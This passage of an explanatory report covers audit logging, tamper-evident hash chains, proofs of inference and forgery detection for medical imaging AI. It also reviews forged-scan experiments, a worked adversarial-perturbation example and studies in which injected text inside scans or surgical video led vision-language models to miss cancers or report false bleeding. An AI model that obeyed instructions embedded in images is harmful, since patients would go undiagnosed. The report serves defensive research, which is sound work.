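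The profile also doesn't cover how a hospital ensures that the verdicts are correct. IHE says hospitals could calculate positive predictive value, for example, but a value based on accepted and rejected marks measures how often radiologists agreed with the software. In the man's case, the radiologist rejected a mark on a real cancer, so the statistics would count a correct mark as a false alarm. They would also leave out cancers that the software didn't mark.

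IHE did not design either profile to record the hash of the model's input or when a mark appeared on the screen, so a hospital has to get these from the orchestrator and the viewer. AIRA also does not cover reporting software, so a hospital has to create its own link between the verdict and the signed text. AIRA has been in trial implementation since June 2025, and IHE may still change it after testing.

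### The ACR-SIIM practice parameter

In the United States, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) have written a joint practice parameter, a professional guideline, for imaging AI. The ACR Council approved it in early May 2026 (SIIM, 2026). The ACR's announcement, *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), describes the guideline in general terms. Under it, practices should keep an inventory of their AI tools with versions and intended uses, monitor performance, define rules for stopping a tool, and follow federal privacy and security requirements, "including strong access controls and logging".

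A preview copy of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* goes into more detail, although it doesn't state whether the Council adopted this wording. Its only direct instruction about audit logs is that practices should log the data that AI tools access and that someone should be able to audit these logs. This is closer to ATNA's purpose than to the investigator's, because the logs would show that the software read the man's scan, but not necessarily what it found.

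Other parts of the preview text would help to fill in the table:

- The inventory should list each model's version, its deployment date and the rules that decide which scans it receives.
- Manufacturers should supply release notes and notify customers before deploying a new version.
- The text encourages manufacturers to disclose which images the model used, whether a run is in progress, complete or rejected, and why the model rejected a scan.
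- Practices may monitor how often users override or modify results.

Practices "should" keep an inventory and "may" record overrides, mainly to find users who need training or models that perform badly. So a practice could follow the text closely and still be unable to tell what the radiologist did with the man's nodule. An inventory lists the version that the practice believes it has deployed, and linking a particular scan to that version means comparing dates.

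The preview text advises against permanently storing AI outputs unless a physician has incorporated them into the usual reporting workflow. The aim is probably to keep unreviewed findings out of patients' records, which is sensible. But a hospital that applied this advice to every system would delete the marks that radiologists rejected, which are the ones an investigator of a missed cancer most needs. The hospital could keep them in a restricted audit log, separate from the patient's record.

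The College's Assess-AI registry will give some practices part of this information anyway. According to Cook, who chaired the guideline's writing committee, it combines the radiologist's report, the DICOM header and the AI output to measure performance. A practice could see from these that the software marked a nodule the report didn't mention, but not whether the viewer displayed the mark.

The guideline is not law, and its preamble describes such documents as educational tools and cautions against using them in litigation. The College's practice parameters take effect on 1 October of the year the Council approves them, so few practices will have had time to adjust their logging to this one.

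### Hash chains

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the log. An administrator who can add entries to an ordinary database can usually change them too. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next. With H as a hash function such as SHA-256:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The logging software starts from a fixed value, h(0), and hashes it together with record 1 to get h(1). It then hashes h(1) together with record 2 to get h(2), and so on. In the man's log, h(7) depends on all seven records.

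Record 2 contains the model version. Suppose that, after the cancer comes to light, someone changes it from 4.2.1 to 4.2.2, a newer version that fixed a known fault. An auditor who recalculates the chain will get a different h(2), and because each later value depends on the one before it, h(3) through h(7) will be different too. If the stored values haven't been changed, they will differ from the recalculated ones from record 2 onwards, and the auditor will know where the change occurred.

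A careful forger would also recalculate h(2) to h(7) and replace the stored values, making the altered chain consistent. Deleting the newest records is even easier. If someone removes records 6 and 7, the remaining five still match their hashes, and the log looks as though the radiologist never rejected the mark.

A hospital can guard against both with an outside anchor, by regularly sending the latest hash to someone the log's administrators don't control, such as a timestamping service, another hospital or a regulator. If the hospital sends out h(7) at noon, anyone who later shortens or rewrites the chain up to that point will be unable to reproduce that value. The recipient gets only 32 bytes and learns nothing about the patient. New records remain vulnerable until the next anchor, so a forger has up to a day to alter them if the hospital sends one hash a day. Hourly anchors would reduce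 that to an hour and take almost no extra resources.

A hash chain protects only what the software wrote to the log. If the AI server reports version 4.2.1 while running 4.2.0, the chain will preserve the wrong number. It also can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

### Merkle trees

To check one record in a hash chain against the latest anchor, an auditor has to recalculate every link after it, which requires all the later records or at least their hashes. A computer can do this in seconds for a log with a million entries, but the hospital may not want to hand over data about thousands of other patients.

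A Merkle tree solves this by hashing records in pairs. With eight records, the software first hashes each record, then combines the eight hashes in pairs to make four, the four to make two, and the two to make one, called the root. The hospital sends the root to the outside party as its anchor.

To prove that record 2 is in the tree, the hospital gives the auditor record 2 and three hashes:

1. The auditor hashes record 2 and combines the result with the hash of record 1, which gives the hash of the first pair.
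2. She combines this with the hash of records 3 and 4, which gives the hash of the first four records.
3. She combines this with the hash of records 5 to 8, which gives the root.

If her result matches the anchored root, record 2 was in the log when the hospital sent the anchor. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

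A similarly short proof can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records in the same order, with new ones only at the end. The technique is mature, since Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that web browsers use to check website certificates, relies on it. For a hospital, getting the scanner, orchestrator, AI software, viewer and reporting system to send their entries to one log is much harder than building the tree.

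### Storage and privacy

An audit log takes up little space. If each AI-assisted scan produced 10 kilobytes of entries, 100,000 scans a year would produce about 1 gigabyte. One uncompressed chest CT with 300 slices of 512 by 512 pixels, at 2 bytes per pixel, takes up about 157 megabytes.

Keeping the images and software that the hashes refer to is expensive. A hash of the thin-slice series is useful only while someone still has those images. Some hospitals delete thin slices after a while and keep only thicker ones for the long term, which would leave an investigator with a hash and no images to check against it. Similarly, nobody can rerun version 4.2.1 of the model unless the vendor or an independent party keeps it in working order, along with the software that prepared the images. Hospitals could require this in their contracts for as long as they keep the scans.

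Privacy rules may require the hospital to delete a patient's log entries eventually. The hospital can do this without breaking the hash chain if it puts only a hash of each record in the chain and stores the record elsewhere. When the retention period ends, it deletes the record and keeps the hash, and the rest of the chain can still be verified.

If the log keeps the hash of a deleted record, someone who suspects that the record said "nodule, right lung, 8 mm" could hash that phrase and many variations of it until one matched. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to each record before hashing it and delete that number along with the record. Without the number, nobody could feasibly find a match by guessing.

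The log also contains sensitive information about staff, including how long each radiologist spent on each scan and how often she disagreed with the software. If managers used override rates to rank radiologists, some might accept software marks they disagreed with to avoid standing out, and the log would no longer record their real judgement. Allowing access to the log only for investigations and agreed quality reviews would reduce this risk.

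### Outputs that can't be repeated and updates that nobody announces

The obvious way to check which model ran is to run it again and compare the results, though this works better for some software than for others. Cook describes AI as probabilistic rather than deterministic, with behaviour that can vary subtly and unpredictably. This fits vision-language models well, because they usually pick each word partly at random. A typical nodule detector has no such random step, so with the same file, settings and hardware it should return the same score or one that differs only in the last decimal places.

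The same model may give slightly different scores for the same scan, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. With a threshold of 0.60, a score could fall from 0.6001 to 0.5999 and the mark would disappear. The log should therefore store the score itself, so that an investigator can distinguish a rounding difference from a different model.

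For a vision-language model, the log should record the prompt, the settings, the exact output text and the seed (the number that starts the random choices). Reusing the seed makes the same output more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so different wording on a rerun is not by itself evidence that anyone altered the log or changed the model.

A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can also update it without telling the hospital, which sees only a version number supplied by the vendor's software. As a simple check, the hospital can send the same set of scans, such as 200 old CTs without patient names, through the system every night. If a nodule detector's scores change noticeably, something in the model, the settings or the software that prepares the scans has changed. With a vision-language model, the hospital would have to compare error rates across many answers, which is less sensitive.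 The nightly test can also miss an update that affects only a kind of scan missing from the set, and it can't prove which model produced any one patient's result.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can supply that proof without revealing the model. It is a piece of data that convinces a checker that someone carried out a calculation correctly, while keeping chosen parts of the calculation secret. For the man's CT, it would work roughly as follows:

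1. Before the model goes into use, the vendor publishes a commitment to its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A commitment is similar to a hash. It fixes the weights without disclosing them.
2. The vendor translates the model into a long list of equations over whole numbers.
3. When the scan arrives, the vendor's computer runs the model and records the intermediate values.
4. The computer produces a proof that the scan, the committed weights and the output together satisfy all the equations.
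5. The hospital checks the proof using the commitment, the scan and the output.

If the vendor had used other weights and got a different output, its chance of producing a proof that passed would be negligible.

The difficulty is that step 4 takes a lot of computing time. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) took 88 seconds to prove one result from an image classifier with 15 million parameters (weights and similar learned numbers). The proof took up 341 kilobytes and could be checked in about 59 milliseconds, but the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. A chest CT with 300 slices has about 79 million pixels, some 77,000 times as many. Since proving time rises roughly with the amount of arithmetic, the same system would have needed weeks or months to prove a comparable network's result on the full scan.

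Provers have become much faster since then. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, proved an inference by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Many open medical vision-language models have a similar number of parameters, though the largest commercial models have far more. Newer systems may have reduced the time further. Fifteen minutes is too slow for a suspected stroke but would be tolerable for a routine chest CT, if the hospital were willing to pay for that much graphics processor time on every scan.

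Most scans don't need a proof. The vendor could commit to each output when delivering it, and the hospital could later request proofs for a random sample. If the vendor used an unapproved model that changed the output in 5% of scans, 60 randomly chosen proofs would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of exposing at least one changed output. At 15 minutes each, the 60 proofs would take 15 hours of computing. For a single disputed scan, an independent expert could rerun the archived model. A zero-knowledge proof would be worth producing only if the vendor refused to show the expert its weights.

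A valid proof still leaves several things to trust. The commitment has to belong to the model that the regulator reviewed, and the scanner's signature has to establish that the scan is authentic. The proof has to cover the preparation of the images, or the vendor could alter the scan before the model processes it. Converting the model to whole numbers involves rounding, so the hospital has to use the rounded model, or the result in the log may differ from the proven one. A programming error in the equations could also let a false proof pass. Even a sound proof doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct, so if version 4.2.1 tends to mistake scars for tumours, those mistakes will still have valid proofs.

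### Attested secure hardware

Attested secure hardware needs much less computation because it runs the model in the normal way and relies on the chip to identify the software. The processor keeps the running program in encrypted memory that the computer's administrator can't read or change. It also hashes the software as it loads and produces an attestation, which is a statement containing that hash, signed with a private key that only the chip should hold.

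To check the man's result, the hospital first sends a fresh random number, so that the vendor can't reuse an old attestation. The secure program analyses the scan, then puts the random number and the hashes of the scan, the model file and the output in its statement. The hospital checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the software's hash is on its list of approved versions. That list has to cover the whole program, because a malicious program could feed an altered scan to an approved model.

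Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, found that confidential computing added less than 7% to computing time for most typical language model queries on a widely used AI processor. It added almost nothing for the largest models they tested, because most of the extra work is encrypting data on its way to and from the processor, and large models spend far longer calculating. A nodule detector that moves a large CT scan into the processor and finishes quickly could have a higher overhead than a language model, so a hospital should measure the overhead on its own software.

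This method depends on the chip's manufacturer being trustworthy and the key inside each chip staying secret. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a device costing less than 1,000 dollars between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that let them forge attestations for Intel processors. They could then also make an Nvidia processor's workload appear protected when it wasn't. On AMD processors, they recovered signing keys from software running in a protected virtual machine, but not the keys that sign AMD's attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, and chip manufacturers generally exclude such attacks from the protection they promise.

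That exclusion matters most when the vendor owns the server. An intruder is unlikely to get into a data centre with such a device, but a vendor that hosts its own model has physical access every day, and the hospital wants to check that vendor's claim. Renting the secure hardware from an independent cloud company would largely solve this, since the vendor could load the model but not open the machine.

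A hospital that runs the software on its own server can hash the model file each time the program starts. Matching hashes give the hospital good evidence that the vendor hasn't silently updated the model. A patient's lawyer has less reason to accept that evidence, because the hospital controls both the server and the log. An attestation from a machine that neither the hospital nor the vendor can tamper with would be more convincing.

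## Experiments with forged scans and radiologists

In several experiments, researchers mixed forged scans with genuine ones and asked radiologists to read them. Radiologists who didn't expect forgeries usually missed them, and a warning helped only partly. Hospitals would have less need for signatures and tamper-evident logs if radiologists could recognise forged scans by eye.

### Cancers added to and removed from lung CTs

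The concern goes back to *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), which presented software that altered a small part of a chest CT to make a healthy patient appear to have lung cancer, or a patient with cancer appear healthy. The software used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one model learns to produce images while a second learns to tell them from real ones.

Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience first read 80 complete scans without knowing that any were forgeries. Thirty showed an injected cancer, 30 came from cancer patients whose nodules the software had erased, and 20 were unaltered. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. On the unaltered scans, they missed one cancer in 30 readings and raised no false alarms. But they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with injected tumours and called 94% of the patients with erased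 tumours healthy. They thought a third of the injected cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and all of them needed follow-up. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had looked abnormal, one radiologist mentioned some noise near one erased nodule and the other two mentioned nothing.

The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, five with injected cancers, five with erased ones and ten unaltered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the injections and 87% of the removals, and two of the three did not correctly identify any of the erased nodules. The warning probably helped more with injections because an injected tumour is there to inspect, whereas a removal leaves only normal-looking tissue. These percentages are rough because they come from only 15 readings of each kind.

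The results section of the same paper gives different success rates for the attack. Before the warning, 99.2% of injections and 95.8% of removals succeeded, and after it, 70% and 90% did. These rates agree with the earlier ones if they also include a lung cancer screening model, counted as fooled every time. For injections after the warning, for example, the attack succeeded in 9 of the radiologists' 15 readings and all 5 of the model's, which makes 14 of 20, or 70%. Mirsky and colleagues report that the model, which had won a million-dollar competition, misdiagnosed every tampered patient. Their own table of results shows that it still flagged cancer in 4 of the 30 patients with erased tumours. The table also shows that the radiologists called these patients healthy in 81 of 90 readings, which is 90% rather than the reported 94%. These corrections are small, and the attack's success rate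 remains high.

A larger weakness is that only three radiologists read the scans, none with more than seven years of experience. Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding more would probably not have changed the results, because these three agreed closely, but their agreement is weak evidence about radiologists in general. The scans also came from a public research collection, whereas in a hospital a radiologist could often compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones.

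The researchers also tried a cruder method, using software to paste ready-made tumours into healthy scans. One of the radiologists recognised all ten fakes but also mistook three of ten genuine scans for fakes. In 2019, a convincing forgery therefore still required purpose-built software.

For the man with the 8 mm nodule, an erased nodule would be more dangerous than an invented one, because after an erasure nothing would prompt another test until he had symptoms. A follow-up CT or a biopsy would probably expose an invented nodule, unless the attacker altered the next scan too. Mirsky and colleagues point out that an invented cancer can still do harm before anyone disproves it, for instance by frightening a political candidate into withdrawing.

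### Forged mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested a model and radiologists on forged mammograms. They trained a model to classify mammograms as cancer or no cancer, then used GANs to add cancerous tissue to normal images and remove it from images with cancer. The model classified 363 of 438 genuine images correctly, but its answer changed on the forged versions of 251 of these (69.1%). It changed for 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with cancer added.

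The model detected 59.5% of the genuine cancers in the test and 65.5% of the forged ones, so it treated the two similarly. The 69.1% therefore does not show a weakness peculiar to AI. A more accurate model might be misled by forged evidence even more often. Image changes designed to fool only a model are a different problem, because they leave the visible findings unchanged.

Five breast radiologists then marked each of 436 images, half of them forged, as real, not real or unsure, without having to make a diagnosis. They identified between 29% and 71% of the forgeries, and their success had no clear relation to experience. The reader who identified 71% also recognised 94% of the genuine images. Another recognised every genuine image but only 35% of the forgeries.

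An earlier session of the experiment showed that suspicion can lead radiologists to doubt genuine scans. Five radiologists viewed 100 genuine mammograms without knowing whether they were real, fake or a mixture. Three of the five failed to recognise at least 40% of them as genuine, and a screening service could not function with that level of doubt.

Zhou and colleagues also tried training the radiologists, who studied 100 pairs of genuine and forged images side by side, with a third image showing the difference, and then took a new test. One reader went from detecting 35% of forgeries to 51%, and recognised genuine images almost as well as before. Another improved from 51% to 65%, but the share of genuine images she recognised fell from 65% to 49%. The least experienced reader got worse, dropping from 44% to 27%, and the other two hardly changed. They were not told what to look for, so better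 teaching might well achieve more. The images were also smaller than the originals and came without the patient's history or earlier mammograms, which may have made the task harder than in a clinic.

### Synthetic X-rays from general-purpose software

Mirsky's and Zhou's groups each had to train their own image generators, but by 2025 a person without the skills to do so could ask ChatGPT for an X-ray. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, published in *Radiology*, Tordjman and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists could recognise these synthetic X-rays. They recruited 17 radiologists in six countries, ranging from residents to one with 40 years of experience, and used 264 X-rays, half genuine and half synthetic. According to Blum (2026), in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, 76% of the radiologists had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

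In the first phase, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various parts of the body and gave a diagnosis for each, without knowing the purpose of the experiment. Half of the images came from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers then asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher. Seven of the 17, or 41%, said that some images were AI-generated.

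The 41% is therefore a share of radiologists, though several accounts present it as a share of images. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots* says radiologists correctly identified fake images 41% of the time when unaware of them, and a journal article, *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, makes the same mistake. A radiologist who noticed a single odd image would count among the seven just like one who noticed all 77, so the 41% cannot be used to calculate how many fakes an unsuspecting radiologist would miss. It does show that ten of the 17 looked at 77 fakes and did not report any artificial images, even when asked.

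In the second phase, the researchers told the radiologists that some images were synthetic and asked them to sort the real images from the synthetic ones. Mean accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from just under 60% to 92%. In the third phase, the radiologists sorted 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen, a generator built specifically for chest X-rays. Mean accuracy was 70%. The press release gives 62% to 78% as the range of the radiologists' scores, but the paper's abstract gives those figures as the 95% confidence interval for the mean, so individual scores probably varied more widely.

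Years of experience made no measurable difference, though specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. In *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026), the readers' most common clue was bone that looked too smooth, noted in 47% of cases. Developers could unintentionally remove clues like this in the next version of a generator.

Tordjman and colleagues gave the same sorting task to four language models that can analyse images. On the GPT-4o X-rays, accuracy was 85.1% for GPT-4o, 82.5% for OpenAI's newer GPT-5, 59.1% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 56.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them found every fake. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen images, so some of its success may have come from familiarity with its own output. The experiment took place between April and August 2025, and newer models may score differently.

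Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer image generators from OpenAI and Google in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They asked four radiologists to judge whether each image in a set of 320 genuine and 1,280 synthetic chest X-rays was real. Each X-ray showed one of four conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The radiologists, who did not know how many images were fake, identified 45.0% of the synthetic ones and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the genuine ones.

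The radiologists were worst at spotting fakes when the generator had added disease to a genuine X-ray of a healthy person. They identified only 34.0% of these images, compared with 56.1% of those generated from a written description alone. They also agreed so little about which altered images were fake that a second opinion would not settle many doubts. Detection improved when Wang and colleagues showed the radiologists the altered images they had missed, each beside a genuine X-ray of the same condition, and told them that one of the two was fake, a hint they would not have at work.

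Earlier studies also found moderate performance. Ten readers were 59.4% accurate on synthetic and real body CT images in *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis* (2021), and 15 specialists averaged 61.35% on knee X-rays in Prezja, Paloneva and colleagues' *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* (2022). People can now make such images more easily.

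An entirely synthetic X-ray is poorly suited to harming a particular patient, because its anatomy will probably not match the patient's earlier images. It is better suited to fraud, because an insurer or a court that receives an X-ray of a broken wrist may have no earlier image to compare it with.

### Automated forgery detectors

Generators leave faint traces in the pixels, such as unusual noise or frequency patterns, and researchers have trained software to detect them. Reported accuracy is often above 90%, but it depends heavily on which forgeries are in the test set. Ali, Basha and colleagues (2025) report 91.5% accuracy on brain scans in *Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles*. They randomly divided one collection of 1,378 scans into training and test sets, so the detector was tested on the same kind of forgeries it was trained on.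 A hospital can't assume that an attacker will use a generator whose forgeries were in the training data.

In *CTForensics*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on forged CT slices from one generator, then tested them on slices from that generator and nine others. The table shows the accuracy of a standard image classifier (ResNet-50), an existing detector that analyses frequency patterns (FreqNet) and the researchers' own detector. Half of the slices in each test were forged, so guessing would score 50%.

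| Source of the forged slices | ResNet-50 | FreqNet | New detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generator used in training | 99.98% | 99.95% | 100.00% |
| Tumours altered with CT-GAN | 50.00% | 98.46% | 89.83% |
| Tumours altered with Stable Diffusion | 50.00% | 97.93% | 91.12% |
| Whole slices, MedSyn | 100.00% | 53.55% | 80.75% |
| Whole slices, Text2CT | 50.05% | 93.08% | 99.22% |
| Mean of all ten sources | 62.31% | 86.51% | 96.01% |

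The standard classifier was almost perfect on the generator it was trained on, but close to chance on six of the nine others. The new detector performed best on average, but FreqNet was better at finding altered tumours, the kind of forgery that would matter most for the man's nodule. A hospital could not have known which detector to choose without knowing what the forger would use.

Even on the MedSyn images, the new detector gave nearly all the forged slices higher scores than the genuine ones. Its accuracy fell to 80.75% because the fixed threshold for calling a slice forged was wrong for that generator. Moving the threshold would fix this, but the hospital would need examples from that generator to know where to set it.

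The test may also have been too easy because the genuine slices all came from a single collection of CT scans, while the altered tumours came from another research group's dataset. A detector could have scored well partly by recognising which collection a slice came from, which would not help in a hospital where genuine and forged scans come from the same machine.

In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) built a detector that was 91.6% accurate across six types of medical image. Seven rival detectors trained on the same images averaged between 60.5% and 71.8%, and three medical specialists scored between 68.5% and 74.1% in their own fields. On retinal images from a generator it had not seen, the new detector was 86.6% accurate, and a few labelled examples raised that by 2.1 percentage points. *MedForge* (2026) reports accuracy above 89% for its own detector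 on four unfamiliar datasets, and much poorer results for the others. Two of those datasets contained only fakes, and the researchers added genuine X-rays from a separate collection, so here too a detector may have scored well by telling the collections apart rather than by recognising fakes.

The best detectors are therefore clearly better than radiologists at this task, and they are getting better at spotting images from unfamiliar generators. However, each test was run by the people who built the winning detector, and about half the images in each set were fake.

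### False alarms when forgeries are rare

In a hospital, far fewer than half of the scans will be forgeries. Suppose that one scan in 10,000 is forged and that a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. Among a million scans, 100 are forged and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises false alarms on 49,995 (5%) of the 999,900 genuine scans. About one in 527 of its 50,090 alerts is therefore for a forged scan.

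A hospital that performs 100,000 scans a year would get about 14 alerts a day from this detector, but only one every five weeks or so would be correct. Staff would soon stop investigating the alerts. Radiologists would do even worse as a general safeguard, because at the sensitivity and specificity that Wang and colleagues measured, only about one in 1,700 of their suspicions would be correct.

The detector needs higher specificity, since almost all its alerts come from genuine scans. At 99.99% specificity, it would raise about 100 false alarms and 95 correct alerts per million scans, which a hospital could handle. But proving that a detector is this good takes a very large test. Li, Tan and colleagues used 14,995 genuine slices, an unusually large number. Even if a detector had raised no false alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 5,000, twice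 the rate that 99.99% specificity allows.

Their detector also classifies each slice separately, and a chest CT may have 300. If it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine slices and its errors were independent, 95% of genuine 300-slice scans (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) would contain at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring slices look alike, so the errors would cluster, but accuracy measured on slices still doesn't indicate how many alerts there would be per patient.

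Checking a signature avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the image looks. If the scanner signed every scan, a genuine scan would pass and an altered one would fail, whatever software the forger used. Lossy compression and expired certificates would also cause some failures, but staff could find and correct the cause. After a detector's false alarm, they would have only a score and an image that looks normal.

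The difference would be greatest if an attacker altered a few scans and demanded money to reveal which ones, a form of blackmail that Mirsky and colleagues describe. If ten scans in an archive of 100,000 were forged, the detector would flag about 5,000 scans and might still miss one of the ten. A hospital with signed scans could find all ten by checking the whole archive automatically, provided the attacker did not have the scanner's key.

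Detectors are more useful for images without a signature, especially when there is already reason to doubt them. If one in ten X-rays submitted with a certain type of insurance claim were forged, about two in three alerts from the same 95% detector would be correct. An insurer could reasonably respond to an alert by asking the hospital for the original file.

### How often forgery happens

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption. These experiments can't measure how common forged scans are in hospital archives, because the researchers made the forgeries themselves or took them from research datasets, and chose how many to include. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, 80% of the X-rays were synthetic.

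Mirsky and colleagues came closest to real conditions when they intercepted and altered CT scans on a working hospital's network during a covert security test. This is good evidence that an intruder could have done the same at that hospital in 2019, but not that one did. Tordjman, quoted by Blum, says hackers already steal patient data and may well try to insert fake data in the future.

A low count of known cases would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that forgery is rare or that it goes unnoticed. The radiologists who read the CT-GAN scans without a warning noticed almost nothing wrong. An insurance fraud might surface when a second hospital repeats the scan. But if someone erased a tumour, the patient's later cancer would look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and an investigator would probably blame the radiologist or the software before suspecting the image.

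Measuring the rate of forgery would require checking scans whether or not anyone suspects them. A group of hospitals could have their scanners sign every image for a year, verify each signature when a radiologist opens the scan, and investigate every failure. If they checked a million scans and found no tampering, the rate of forgery between scanner and radiologist in those hospitals would very probably be below three in a million. Even at three in a million, a detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity would raise more than 17,000 false alarms for each forgery it caught.

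## Experiments with inputs altered to mislead the model

Researchers have also altered scans in ways that mislead only the model, unlike forged scans, which show a false finding to everyone. A radiologist would see the same nodule, perhaps with a few words of text on the image, but the model's answer changes. Since anyone who reads the scan can still reach the right diagnosis, the danger is greatest where people rely on the model without looking at the scan themselves.

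### Small changes that add up

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an input that makes a model err. If x is the scan and f(x) is the model's answer, the perturbation is a change d for which

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change, and e is a limit low enough that people don't notice the difference.

A toy model shows how this can happen. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the image as cancerous if the total is above zero. Suppose it analyses one slice of the man's CT, which has 512 by 512 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The total for this slice is +2, so the classifier correctly reports cancer.

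If someone darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 1/255 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, the change is too small to see. Each pixel lowers the score by only about 0.00004, but all 262,144 together lower it by about 10.3. The score falls to −8.3 and the classifier labels the lung healthy, although the nodule is as visible as before.

Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.02, because most of the changes would cancel out. A model can therefore perform well on noisy scans and still fail on a change computed to mislead it.

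Researchers have proposed several explanations for why altered inputs can mislead neural networks. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* mentions a shortage of training data for inputs with many dimensions, and notes that linear models are vulnerable too.

### Motives in medicine

Computer scientists had described this weakness by 2014. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues warned in the journal *Science* that people in healthcare might have reasons to exploit it. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such attacks in ophthalmology, summarises their argument. In one of their hypothetical examples, official guidelines require insurance to cover a procedure once a patient meets certain criteria. If software judges those criteria from an eye image, a clinic that earns money from the procedure has a reason to alter borderline images.

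Finlayson and colleagues also gave technical reasons for concern. Experts often disagree about borderline cases, so a wrong answer on one may not look suspicious. Medical images are highly standardised, so an alteration doesn't have to survive changes in lighting or position. Many medical models also share the same basic structure, which makes it easier to attack several at once. In line with this, *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes prepared on open models also misled closed ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, though less effectively.

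### False text in images of cancer

Vision-language models can also be misled without computed noise, because they can read text in an image and don't reliably separate it from the user's request. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an instruction in the input data, which the model follows as if the user had given it. An ordinary nodule detector takes no instructions, so the problem mainly concerns general-purpose models. According to Mesko, the FDA had authorised no device of that kind as of September 2026, but doctors and patients can already upload images to public chatbots.

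In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and tissue slides. They asked each model to describe the image, with and without an injected instruction to ignore the cancer, and counted how often it missed the lesion.

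| Model | Missed without injection (answers) | Missed with injection (answers) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% (54) | 70% (81) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% (54) | 57% (162) |
| GPT-4o | 22% (54) | 89% (162) |
| Reka Core | 41% (54) | 92% (104) |

The injection raised the miss rate for every type of image with a separately reported average. The increase was 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy, and about 60 for CT and tissue slides. Text that people could easily overlook was about as effective as conspicuous text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less effective against the Claude models.

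The 54 answers without injection came from only 18 images, which each model described three times. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of lesions with the less visible text, fewer than with no injection, probably because results vary by chance. Even so, an increase from 22% to 89% is far too large to be due to chance. Every image showed a cancer, so the experiment could not measure how often the models would report cancer in healthy patients.

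Clusmann and colleagues tried to protect the models by adding ethical instructions to the prompt, having a second copy of the model check the first answer for malicious content, and combining the two. None of these defences helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ethical instructions reduced the share of successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8%, a rate that would still be unacceptable in a hospital.

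### Surgical video

A follow-up published in July 2026 found the same weakness in models that interpret video. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, gave four models 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies. The tasks included finding polyps, recognising bleeding and checking whether a sponge or needle was still inside the patient. The researchers then added a false statement to either the question or the video.

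| Model | Accuracy without injection | False text in the question | False text throughout the video |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 65% | 21% | 24% |

False text could also lead models to report findings that weren't there. On ten clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3% when text in the video falsely indicated bleeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant model overall and occasionally warned that the text didn't match the scene.

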